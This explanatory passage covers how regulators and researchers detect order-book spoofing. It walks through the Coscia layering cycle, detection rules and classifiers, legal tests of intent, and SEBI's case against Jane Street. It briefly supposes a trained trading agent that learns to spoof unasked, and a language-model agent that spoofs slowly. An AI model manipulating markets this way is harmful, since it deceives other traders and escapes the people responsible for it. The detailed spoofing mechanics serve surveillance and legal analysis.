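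One of the most detailed public descriptions is in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) to Michael Coscia, whom the British regulator fined $903,176. In 2011 he traded oil futures on ICE Futures Europe with a program he had designed. The notice calls his method layering, which is spoofing with several orders at different prices. One Brent contract, or lot, covers 1,000 barrels. This is the notice's example:

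| Milliseconds | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Offered to buy 17 lots at $115.86, the best buying price at the time |
| 23 | Offered to sell 122 lots at $115.89 |
| 122 | Offered to sell 85 lots at $115.88 |
| 231 | Offered to sell 54 lots at $115.87 |
| 232–234 | Bought 17 lots at $115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled all three large sell orders |
| 294 | Offered to sell 17 lots at $115.88 |
| 316–550 | Offered to buy 99, 88 and 122 lots at rising prices |
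| 579 | Sold 17 lots at $115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled all three large buy orders |

The order book below shows the situation at 231 milliseconds. Coscia's quantities are real and everyone else's are invented.

| Lots buyers want | Price | Lots others offer | Lots Coscia offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 115.89 | 20 | 122 |
| | 115.88 | 15 | 85 |
| | 115.87 | 0 | 54 |
| 25, including Coscia's 17 | 115.86 | | |
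| 20 | 115.85 | | |

Before the large orders arrived, buyers wanted 45 lots and sellers offered 35. A quarter of a second later, sellers seemed to be offering 296. Anyone who took this imbalance as a sign that the price was about to fall would rather sell at $115.86 immediately than wait for $115.88. The public feed didn't show that one person had placed 88% of the sell orders. The program then did the same thing in reverse and made two cents a barrel on 17 lots, or $340, in about six tenths of a second.

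The cycle leaves four signs: large orders on one side of the book, a fill on the other side, quick cancellation of the large orders, and repetition. All four were extreme in Coscia's case. The average order displayed in Brent was 2 lots, while his averaged 40. His large orders typically made up 75% of the market's depth within five ticks of the best prices. Only 0.1% of them traded in full, compared with 44.5% of his small ones. He typically placed and cancelled more than a thousand large orders a day.

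An analyst can learn more about the strategy from a less obvious detail, which is how the program reacted to partial fills. If someone bought even part of a large sell order, the program immediately cancelled the rest, but it did not do this when the small order was partly filled. A trader who really wanted to sell 261 lots would normally welcome the first sale. Anyone with the audit trail can check how an account reacts to partial fills.

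Profit is a poorer guide. Coscia made $279,920 in six weeks before costs, but he lost $9,350 in one of his three products.

### Threshold rules

The simplest detectors turn these signs into limits on size, price and time. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, applied six such rules to 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. Their data had masked trader IDs, so they could match orders from the same trader. They flagged a sell order as possible spoofing if it met all of these conditions (the rules for buy orders are the mirror image):

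1. The trader eventually cancels it.
2. Its price is lower than the best existing offer.
3. It arrives within one second after a buy order from the same trader.
4. It is larger than that buy order.
5. The trader cancels it within one second after the buy order trades or is withdrawn.
6. The trader sells nothing during the second in which it arrives.

The rules flagged an average of 128 orders per stock per day. The trader's smaller order on the other side traded in only five of these cases. In the rest, the trader cancelled both orders. This could be a failed attempt at spoofing, but a market maker withdrawing its quotes after some news might leave much the same record. The five cases in which the smaller order traded are therefore better evidence of spoofing than the full 128.

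Nobody knows how many of the flagged orders were spoofs, so Brogaard and colleagues tested the rules indirectly. In the five days after the SEC publicised a manipulation case, their measure of successful spoofing fell by 0.19 standard deviations in stocks that also traded in the United States, compared with stocks that traded only in Canada. This suggests that the measure responds to legal risk, as real spoofing should, but it doesn't show which of the flagged orders were spoofs.

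Strict rules also miss a lot of spoofing. Coscia's first two sell orders would fail the second rule, because neither was below the best existing offer of $115.88. The third order passes the first five rules. But the program sold its 17 lots 348 milliseconds later, in the second half of the cycle, so the sixth rule would exclude the order whenever the order and the sale fell in the same second. If cycles start at random moments, that happens about two thirds of the time. Brogaard and colleagues drew their rules from court cases, including Coscia's, and expect to undercount spoofing.

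The time limits cause problems too, because they exclude slow spoofing. *Cross-Market Spoofing* (Stenfors, Doraghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a NatWest trader who offered to buy 10 Treasury bond futures in July 2012 and waited almost 159 seconds before offering to sell 500. The buy order traded 24 milliseconds later, and the trader cancelled the sell order within another second. NatWest later pleaded guilty to fraud, but the third rule would exclude the sell order because it came so long after the buy order. The rule would also exclude a language-model agent that spoofed by placing one order every five minutes.

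The size of the false order relative to the genuine one has no natural limit either. The NatWest trader's false order was 50 times as large as the genuine one, and Coscia's three sell orders together were 15 times as large as his purchase. *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (Banares, 2025) reports a case in which the ratio was 5 to 1.

The right price limit depends on what other traders can see. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts. They looked for orders that had little chance of trading but still gave the impression of a large imbalance under the exchange's disclosure rule. They found that spoofing orders became much rarer after the exchange changed that rule. The second Canadian rule would exclude these orders, because it requires a price better than any already in the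 book. A surveillance team that copies its limits from another market may therefore be searching the wrong prices.

### Whether the order could have paid

A different kind of detector estimates whether an order could have made money for a spoofer by moving the price. Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet developed one for cryptocurrency exchanges in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

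1. Describe the recent flow of orders, including their size and their distance from the best prices.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probabilities of different price movements from that flow.
3. For each large order, use the predictions to estimate how much a spoofer with a genuine order on the other side would expect to gain.
4. Flag the order if the expected gain is positive.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 tokens and places a false order to sell 2,000. The false order lowers the expected purchase price by 3 cents, which is worth $3. There is a 1% chance that someone buys the 2,000 tokens first, which would cost the trader 5 cents on each, or $100, so the expected cost is $1. The expected gain is $2, so the detector flags the order.

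Placing the false order closer to the market price might lower the purchase price by 4 cents but raise the chance of an unwanted sale to 5%. The trader would then expect to gain $4 and lose $5, so the detector would not flag the order. Fabre and Challet found that distance from the best price matters a great deal for predicting price movements, and that detectors that ignore it fit the data poorly.

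The method has a clear advantage over fixed limits because it adjusts to each market automatically. Applied to four days of orders from December 2024, it showed that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market.

It is hard to believe that nearly a third of large orders were spoofs. A genuine order to sell 2,000 tokens would affect the price just as much as a false one, and its owner may not have been trying to buy anything. The result is best read as the share of large orders that could have worked as spoofs. An analyst needs account identifiers to check whether the same person also had an order on the other side.

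The method can also miss spoofing that doesn't work. A profit test might well have missed Navinder Sarao, whose orders probably had little effect on prices.

### Classifiers and their training cases

Classifiers learn the difference between spoofing and ordinary trading from examples. A recent one comes from Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*. Its input is 25 consecutive snapshots of the five best prices on each side of the book, plus 13 measures such as the recent quantity of cancellations. The best version processes them like this:

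1. A neural network compresses the snapshots into a short list of numbers. It learns to do this by trying to rebuild the original snapshots from the list.
2. A second network combines the list with the 13 measures. Contrastive learning adjusts this network so that manipulated examples end up close to each other and far from normal ones.
3. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary around normal examples, scores each new case by how far outside the boundary it falls.

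The support vector machine with the two networks found 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alerts were correct. Without the networks, it found 74%, and only 16% of its alerts were correct.

Lin and Yang took one day of Nasdaq records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel, which contained no known spoofing, and inserted artificial cycles of manipulated orders. These orders made up 5% of the test data but only 0.03% of the training data. The test results imply a false alarm rate of about 7.5%. If spoofing were as rare in the test data as in the training data, and nothing else changed, only about one alert in 250 would be correct.

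The artificial cycles also differ from the documented ones. Lin and Yang split a total of five to six times the average order size into 10 to 15 false orders, so each was smaller than an average order, whereas Coscia's large orders were about 20 times the average. Traders in a historical record also can't react to orders inserted later, so the researchers had to specify the fill themselves. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) instead simulates the whole market so that other traders can respond, but its results depend on how realistic those simulated traders are.

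Other researchers make labels from rules. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) used thresholds to find suspected spoofing in ether on the Kraken exchange, then added hand labels for some orders the thresholds missed. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) used weak supervision, which generally means training on rough, automatic labels instead of confirmed cases. A network trained either way may pick up subtler patterns than the original rules, but close agreement with its labels mostly shows that it can reproduce the labelers' judgments.

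Enforcement cases provide better labels, but there are few of them and they arrive late. The CFTC's May 2026 order, *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, concerns trading in 2019. It refers to approximately 50 occasions but lists none individually. The FCA's notice describes only one of Coscia's cycles in full. Even in November 2026, *TradeGauntlet*, a study of controls on trading agents, had no external labels of manipulation to use.

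Exchanges hold far more cases, but *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) points out that their surveillance systems are proprietary, so outside researchers can't check the systems' accuracy.

Enforcement labels also over-represent spoofers who were easy to catch. According to WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases*, a surveillance analyst at ICE noticed in mid-2011 that one trader in crude oil futures was setting off hundreds of alerts a day. ICE also used a monitoring tool to identify Coscia's pattern. A classifier trained on such cases will mostly learn to detect spoofing that existing tools already catch.

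Unlabeled cases are just as much of a problem, because nobody has established that they are innocent. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) tested a detector on a different scheme, in which a trader allegedly traded Indian bank shares to move their index and profit from options on it. The regulator had identified ten such days in the 2024 test data. The detector flagged 41 of the 209 trading days, including all ten, so 24% of its alerts were correct if the other 31 flagged days were clean.

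Chen and Hybinette suspect that some of the other 31 days involved undiscovered manipulation, because almost the same mix of features explained those alerts. This is weak evidence, since the detector flagged all 41 days using only three features. They would probably look alike even if nobody had manipulated the market on any of the 31.

### Why most alerts can be false

Detectors can look excellent in tests and still be nearly useless when spoofing is rare. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a market produces 1,000,000 order sequences and 100 of them are real spoofing. A detector catches 99% of the real cases and has a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of legitimate sequences:

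| | Spoofing | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the alerts are correct. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the whole list would take almost 1,700 hours.

Catching more spoofers would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, since even a perfect catch rate would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. If a paper reports how much spoofing its detector catches but omits the false alarm rate and a realistic estimate of how common spoofing is, it leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know.

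Counting alerts per account helps an analyst distinguish repeated spoofing from false alarms. If an honest account has 100 sequences and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it should get about one alert. Fewer than one such account in ten million would get ten or more. An account with hundreds of alerts a day would stand out immediately.

False alarms aren't independent. If a market maker's normal way of quoting sets off the detector once, it will probably do so all day, so the accounts with the most alerts will include honest firms with unusual habits. Counting alerts also makes infrequent spoofers harder to catch. The roughly 50 occasions in the Lebental case were spread over about nine months, or one or two a week.

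### Innocent reasons to cancel

Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019), a guide for lawyers, notes that most orders in securities and commodities markets go unfilled and that several legal strategies involve cancelling orders before they trade. Market making is one example. Suppose a firm keeps orders at five prices on each side of the book and replaces all ten whenever the market moves a tick. If the market moves 2,000 times in a day, the firm cancels about 20,000 orders. It might trade only 500 of its orders and still be making markets legitimately. A high cancellation rate alone is therefore almost no evidence of spoofing.

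An account's behavior after a fill is more informative. A market maker that has just bought 17 lots normally wants to sell them, so it should keep its sell orders in the book or lower their price. Immediately after buying 17 lots, Coscia's program withdrew offers to sell 261, and then offered only 17 for sale.

Even this test has exceptions. The fill may signal that a large seller has arrived, and a careful market maker might then briefly withdraw all its orders to reconsider. The firm may also have sold a related contract elsewhere and no longer need to sell this one. An analyst would want to check, over hundreds of fills, whether the account usually comes back with new sell orders of a similar size.

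Pinging, a harder case, means placing a limit order between the best buying and selling prices and cancelling it very soon if it doesn't trade. Some exchanges accept orders that are hidden from the public book. Regulators have worried that fast traders use pinging to find these hidden orders and then trade ahead of their owners. Xu (2015), in *Optimal Strategies of High Frequency Traders*, asked how much pinging a trader would do without that motive.

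The trader in Xu's model quotes 100 shares on each side and has two reasons to ping. If it has bought more shares than it wants, it can offer some inside the gap between the best buy and sell prices, which is cheaper than selling at the market price. And if buy orders heavily outweigh sell orders, the price will probably rise, so the trader can bid slightly more than everyone else to get shares first. If the imbalance then disappears, the trader no longer has a reason to bid and cancels the order.

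Xu fitted the model to Nasdaq records for Intel, Qualcomm and Amazon from June 2012 and ran 10,000 simulations for each stock. Pinging made up about 20% of the trader's choices for Intel and almost 50% for Amazon. The model matched around 70% or more of the pinging in the real data, but less than half when Xu removed either of the two motives.

Xu compared overall shares of activity and did not explain individual orders, so this doesn't mean that 70% of real pinging orders were innocent. The model also assumes that the trader's orders have no effect on the rest of the book, so manipulation could never be profitable in it. But it is good evidence that ordinary motives can produce a great deal of pinging, and a detector based only on price and speed would flag this trader constantly. The fourth Canadian rule would protect the trader, because its buy and sell orders are the same size.

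### Spoofing across markets and accounts

So far the genuine order and the false one have been in the same book and in the same trader's name. Neither is necessary. In May 2014 a NatWest trader placed a false order to buy Treasury bond futures while trying to sell the bonds themselves. Other traders expect the two prices to move together, so apparent demand for the futures made the bonds more attractive as well. As Stenfors and colleagues describe the case, the two markets' records would have shown this:

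| Market | What its record would show |
|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury bonds | A sale of $2 million in bonds |
| Treasury bond futures | An order to buy 210 contracts, cancelled after 3.1 seconds |

Neither market's record is suspicious by itself, because the bond record contains no large cancelled order and the futures record contains no fill on the other side. According to the CFTC, Lebental used the same method, usually placing genuine orders for bonds on the BrokerTec platform and false orders for futures on the Chicago Board of Trade. CME operates both venues, so one company held both sets of records. If the venues had unrelated operators, someone would first have to combine their records and work out that the same person had placed both orders.

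Spoofing across two markets lowers the risk of detection. It may also appeal to spoofers because the futures market is often deeper, so they can place a larger false order there without it looking out of place.

Currencies offer spoofers more possibilities because exchange rates are linked by arithmetic. If a euro costs $1.25 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 125 yen, so a false order in either dollar market can affect the euro-yen price. Stenfors and colleagues looked for this effect in order book snapshots taken every tenth of a second between October 2013 and February 2015. They found that large orders some way from the best price in the euro-dollar or dollar-yen market had predictable effects on euro-yen. This shows that a spoofer could profit from the link, but they did not identify anyone who had.

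Colleagues can also spoof together. The FCA (2022) described one trader placing an order he wanted to fill and a colleague placing a much larger order on the opposite side. The traders disputed this account before the Upper Tribunal in *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025). Rules that match orders by trader ID, like the Canadian ones, would miss this kind of spoofing. An analyst could match orders by firm instead, but a large firm nearly always has someone buying while someone else is selling, so this would also flag ordinary trading.

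Widening the search to other products also increases the chance of false alarms, because an innocent purchase in one product can coincide with an innocent cancellation in another. With 100 products, there are 100 ways to put both orders in the same book, but 9,900 ways to put the genuine order in one product and the false order in another. A surveillance team can limit false alarms by checking only closely related products, such as a bond and its future. The known cases involve such products, at least partly because investigators have looked there.

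## From a suspicious pattern to proof of intent

An alert that passes an analyst's checks still only describes what an account did. To penalise the trader, an authority must also satisfy a legal test, and these tests differ in how much the authority must prove about the trader's state of mind.

### Intent to cancel and misleading signals

Congress banned spoofing in US futures markets in 2010. The Commodity Exchange Act defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The order does not have to move the price or earn the trader anything, but the trader must have planned the cancellation when placing it. The CFTC said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors in a criminal case must prove the intent beyond reasonable doubt, while the CFTC in a civil case only has to show that it is more likely than not.

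Intending to cancel an order is different from expecting to cancel it. A market maker expects to cancel most of its orders but is willing to trade whenever someone accepts its price, while a spoofer wants its orders to go unfilled.

Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This definition doesn't mention intent. Traders can defend an order by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts, so they bear part of the burden of explanation. Intent does matter in criminal cases, because a companion directive requires EU countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

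Even so, the European test depends on the trader's objective. If Michael Coscia had wanted to sell 261 lots of Brent crude, his orders would have looked the same to everyone else, but the signal they sent would have been true. A regulator has to infer that he didn't want to sell, but it can do so from his conduct, without proving what he was thinking.

### Coscia and his programmer

Coscia's trading led to penalties under both approaches. The FCA fined him under older British rules that also covered the impression his orders gave. American prosecutors then had to convince a Chicago jury that he had intended to cancel.

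The order data against Coscia were about as strong as such data can be. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), he filled about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and 0.08% of his large ones. His average order was roughly 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.6.

The jury also heard Jeremiah Park, who had written the program, testify that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The program was designed to keep these orders from trading, and it cancelled them after a set time, as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small order had traded in full.

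The jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the law was too vague, because traders legitimately use orders that cancel themselves under certain conditions. The court replied that those traders want their orders filled if the conditions are right, while a spoofer never does.

Park's testimony probably mattered more for ruling out innocent explanations of the strategy, such as a cautious risk limit or bad code, than for identifying it.

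### Chats at JPMorgan

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle cases brought by the Justice Department, the CFTC and the SEC. The CFTC found that over about eight years, traders on the bank's precious metals and Treasury desks had placed hundreds of thousands of orders they meant to cancel. Many of these traders entered orders by hand, so there was often no program to examine for evidence of their plan.

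Chats helped fill that gap. In one from 2012, a trader described his orders as a bit of showmanship to fool the algorithms. Former traders also pleaded guilty and cooperated. The bank admitted the conduct under an agreement that let it avoid a criminal trial, so its settlement doesn't show how a jury would have weighed the evidence. Juries heard cases against individual traders in 2022, and one convicted Michael Nowak and Gregg Smith, two senior members of the metals desk, of spoofing and fraud but acquitted them of racketeering conspiracy.

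The CFTC also found that JPMorgan had failed to supervise its traders despite repeated warnings. That finding did not depend on whether managers intended any of the cancellations.

### Flotron and Thakkar

In 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at UBS. Prosecutors had trading records showing small orders on one side of the book and large, quickly cancelled ones on the other, and a former colleague who said he had learned to spoof by watching Flotron. But the court had thrown out the charges about individual trades because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, leaving only a conspiracy charge.

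Conspiracy requires an agreement. A trader can copy the person at the next desk without one, and order records can't show an agreement. Flotron's acquittal of conspiracy therefore doesn't establish that his orders were genuine, or that trading data are generally too weak to support a conviction.

Jitesh Thakkar's case was about what a programmer knew. His company had built a program for Navinder Sarao, the trader in the flash crash case, with a function that moved an order to the back of the queue whenever other orders joined behind it. The function was suspicious because a trader who wants an order filled normally wants it near the front. Sarao testified for the prosecution.

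Sarao's testimony did not establish an agreement with Thakkar, and the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy midway through the 2019 trial. The jury could not agree whether he had knowingly helped Sarao spoof, and prosecutors dropped the case. The code was good evidence of what the program did, and Sarao had admitted what he used it for, but neither proved what the programmer knew. A company that sells a general-purpose trading agent would know even less about its customers' plans.

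### Jane Street on 17 January 2024

In July 2025 India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indexes to profit from options. The allegations concern completed trades, not cancelled orders. Chen and Hybinette used ten suspicious days from this case to test their detector.

A call option gains value when an index rises, and a put option when it falls. SEBI's interim order, in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), examines one day in detail. Options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, expired that afternoon. Jane Street's trades were as follows, in billions of rupees:

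| Time | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–11:47 | Bought 43.7 | Added positions equivalent to selling 321 of the index |
| 11:49–15:30 | Sold 53.7 | Closed some positions and let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 | Gained 7.3 |

SEBI infers that Jane Street bought shares in the morning to hold up the index. This made calls expensive and puts cheap for the many small investors who trade only options, so the firm could sell the calls and buy the puts at good prices. It then sold the shares to push the index down before the options expired. While it was active, the firm accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the bank shares and their futures.

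Jane Street says it was doing conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Index arbitrage means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Selling a call and buying a put at the same level amounts to selling the index, so an arbitrageur who finds the index more expensive in options than in shares would make the same morning trades. Once the options expire, the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares and sells them.

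### Testing the two explanations

The order contains enough option prices to check whether there was anything to arbitrage. At the end of the first minute of trading, the index stood at 46,814. A call at 47,000 cost 479.90 and the matching put cost 144.90. Selling the call and buying the put was therefore like selling the index at 47,000 + 479.90 − 144.90 = 47,335. Repeating the calculation during the first eight minutes gives:

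| Minute | Index from share prices | Index implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

All ten pairs of options in the order give a value between 47,330 and 47,338 for the first figure, so one odd price can't explain the gap. The options were expensive relative to the shares, and the obvious response was to buy shares and sell through the options.

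These prices are also evidence against SEBI's account of those minutes. If option traders had been following an artificially high index, the level implied by their prices should have risen with it. Instead, the implied level fell by almost 150 points while the index rose by more than 360. SEBI could answer that the implied level would have fallen further without Jane Street's share purchases, and the prices can't rule that out.

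The quantities Jane Street traded are hard to reconcile with arbitrage alone. An arbitrageur normally buys about as much of the index as it sells. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street sold the equivalent of 87.5 billion rupees of the index through options and bought 5.7 billion rupees of shares and futures in the six largest banks, a ratio of 15 to 1. Over the whole morning the ratio was more than 7 to 1. Arbitrage within these markets can explain only a small part of the options position, and the rest was a bet that the index would fall.

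A bet of that kind is legal. Jane Street may have thought the options were too expensive and been unable to buy enough shares, since the day's trading in Bank Nifty options was worth 353 times the trading in the shares. Its share sales are harder to explain, because they began at 11:49, while its bearish options position was still growing. The firm told SEBI that its trades were meant to "manage overall delta", where delta is the size of a position measured as an equivalent holding of the index. But selling shares would have increased an overall bet on a fall, so this explanation works only if the firm had an offsetting position elsewhere or wanted the larger bet.

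Some of SEBI's other evidence is weak. A hedge often loses money when the position it protects makes a profit, so the losses on the share trades are weak evidence for SEBI's claim that those trades had no economic purpose of their own. To measure pressure on prices, SEBI compared each trade's price with the previous trade's and added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street's morning trades in the shares pushed the index up by 49,048 points and everyone else's pushed it down by 49,194.

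The index was only about 46,600 points at the open, so these figures can't be estimates of how far anyone moved it. Suppose a share's trades alternate between 100.00, when someone sells, and 100.05, when one particular buyer buys. After a thousand rounds the buyer's total is 50 rupees, even though the price has not risen overall. The measure does show that Jane Street was often willing to pay more than the last price. That and its large share of trading make some upward pressure likely, but the amount is unknown.

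SEBI ranked the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and narrowed them down mostly by looking for expiry days and suspicious trading. It added one day from an earlier review and ended up with 18, of which 15 followed the January pattern. SEBI says it used profit only to select days for examination, which is reasonable for finding cases, but the options will nearly always have made money on days chosen this way. A fairer test of the strategy would include days on which the firm made similar trades and lost.

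### Trading into the close

SEBI alleges a simpler scheme on the other three days. On 10 July 2024, for example, Jane Street held options that would gain from a fall and sold bank shares and futures heavily in the last hour. SEBI calls this "extended marking the close", meaning trading late in the day to move a closing price.

It alleges that Jane Street did the same in reverse on 15 May 2025, three months after the exchange warned the firm about its trading. Between 13:26 and the close, Jane Street bought 49 billion rupees of futures on companies in the Nifty 50 index and 25 billion of futures on the index itself. Its options position went from bearish at the open, equivalent to 171 billion rupees, to bullish at the close, equivalent to 383 billion.

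Ordinary index arbitrage doesn't explain this, because an arbitrageur buys in one market and sells in the other, while here both sets of trades would gain if the index rose. Another innocent explanation is that Jane Street still expected a rise and may have bought futures to replace the exposure it would lose when its options expired at the close. Its trades over the next few days would help to test this. If it kept the futures, this explanation is plausible, but if it sold them the next morning, SEBI's reading becomes much more likely.

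The evidence in the order makes the firm's late trades seem harder to defend than its trades in the opening minutes of 17 January. But the order shows only the firm's positions in India, and a position abroad could change how these trades should be interpreted.

### The state of the Indian proceedings

SEBI inferred intent from the trades "by preponderance of probability", meaning more likely than not. One rule it cites covers people who knowingly create a misleading appearance of trading. Another covers any act that amounts to manipulating a price or benchmark, and it doesn't include the word "knowingly". Indian law therefore gives SEBI one rule that resembles the American approach and one that is closer to the European approach.

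The regulator put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, about $503 million, and temporarily barred Jane Street from trading. The ban ended on 18 July 2025 after the firm deposited the money, but it had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

Tiwari's *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'* reports that the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, alleging bias and the denial of crucial documents. The current dispute is about access to documents, not whether the firm manipulated the market. According to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), SEBI's lawyer said that the regulator was still investigating and had issued neither a formal notice of charges nor a final decision, and that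 the firm had not replied to the interim order.

At a hearing in September 2026, the firm said that earlier reports by the exchange and SEBI's surveillance department had found no evidence of manipulation. According to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), the reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the 17 January trades. If the firm's description is right, two teams studied much of the same trading and did not find what the third did. The third team may have looked more closely, so this doesn't show that it was wrong, but it suggests that the pattern alone doesn't make manipulation obvious.

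In October Jane Street's lawyer argued that bank shares had sometimes risen while the firm was selling. This is only modest evidence, because the shares might have risen more without the sales. SEBI's lawyer said the firm should explain its strategies instead of asking for more documents, and that SEBI would probably lift the order if the explanation was satisfactory.

Jane Street also wants to know who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI has given it prices, quantities and times, but removed the counterparties' names, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI calls the names irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion. But SEBI's theory is that the firm misled small investors, so it matters whether small investors or other professional firms were buying Jane Street's calls.

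The tribunal reserved its order on 21 October (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026)), and no ruling had been reported by early December. SEBI has meanwhile acted against two related Indian companies, which allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit from options (The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026)).

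### When nobody wrote the pattern down

At one point in its order, SEBI says that Jane Street "and its trading systems were aware" that prices were temporarily artificial. For a conventional program, this loosely means that its designers knew what it would do. It is much less clear what it would mean for a strategy that emerged from training.

Suppose a firm trains a reinforcement learner to maximise profit in a simulated market. The agent discovers that it buys more cheaply if it first places large sell orders and then cancels them. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it. Other traders would see much the same pattern as Coscia's, but investigators would have no witness like Park, no chat messages, and no line of code that explains the cancellations.

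One response is to keep looking for intent in the people who built or deployed the agent. This fits existing American law and reserves the most serious penalties for people who chose to deceive. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher criticises this approach, arguing that software can't legally form the required state of mind and that proving it in the humans behind the software is close to impossible except in egregious cases. The approach can also reward ignorance, because a firm that never examines its agent's trading leaves less evidence of intent than one that does.

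A warning weakens that excuse. If an exchange tells a firm that its agent appears to be spoofing and the firm changes nothing, a court could more easily infer that the firm accepts the strategy as its own. Investigators would then need to prove what the firm knew and when, a more familiar task than finding intent in a neural network.

Another approach is to judge whether the firm took enough care. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would apply the usual tests of intent when people closely supervise a transparent system, and would give more weight to whether deploying the system was reasonable as it becomes more autonomous and harder to understand. Rules on supervision already take this approach in part. The CFTC used them against JPMorgan, and European rules require firms to have controls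 that stop their algorithms from being used for market abuse.

Yesha Yadav explains in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that negligence requires a standard of reasonable care, which is hard to set when even careful firms can't fully predict how their algorithms will behave. A regulator could require tests in simulated markets, but an agent may pass them and then learn new behaviour from real trading. Recklessness isn't enough to prove spoofing under American law, so careless deployment would have to be a separate offence, probably with a lighter penalty.

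The third option is liability for the effect of the trading, with no need to prove what anyone intended or knew. Europe's regulation comes closest to this. Strict liability gives firms a strong reason to find out what their agents are doing. Yadav objects that it could make useful trading too expensive, because firms would have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

It may also be harder to apply than it sounds. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that opaque learning systems can defeat legal tests of causation as well as intent. If several agents respond to each other's orders, it can be unclear which one produced a misleading price. A regulator would still have to distinguish a misleading large order from a genuine one, which requires some account of what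 the agent was trying to do.

In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022), Hal Ashton tries to define intent in a way that can apply to software. On this view, a trading agent intends to cancel its large orders if it places them because of what it expects to gain by cancelling them. An investigator with a copy of the agent could disable cancellation and see whether it still places the orders. If it stops, cancellation was probably part of the plan, although an honest market maker would also stop quoting if it could never withdraw a quote. The investigator would also need to check whether the agent places the large orders only when it has a small one waiting on the other side. Even a clear result would establish only what the agent was doing, and a court would still have to decide which person or company is responsible.

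## Reading traders' behaviour in prediction markets

In the cases so far, investigators worked mostly from confidential records. On the prediction market Polymarket, anyone can read every completed trade and, once an event is over, check who bet correctly. Researchers, campaigners and data companies have used these records to estimate how much of the trading is automated, how much is fake and how much relies on secret information.

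### What Polymarket and Kalshi record

For each question, Polymarket has Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Suppose one wallet (a blockchain account) offers 60 cents each for 100 Yes shares, and another offers 40 cents each for 100 No shares. The two prices add up to $1, so Polymarket can match the orders. A program on the Polygon blockchain then takes $60 from the first wallet and $40 from the second, creates 100 shares of each kind, and logs the trade (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025).

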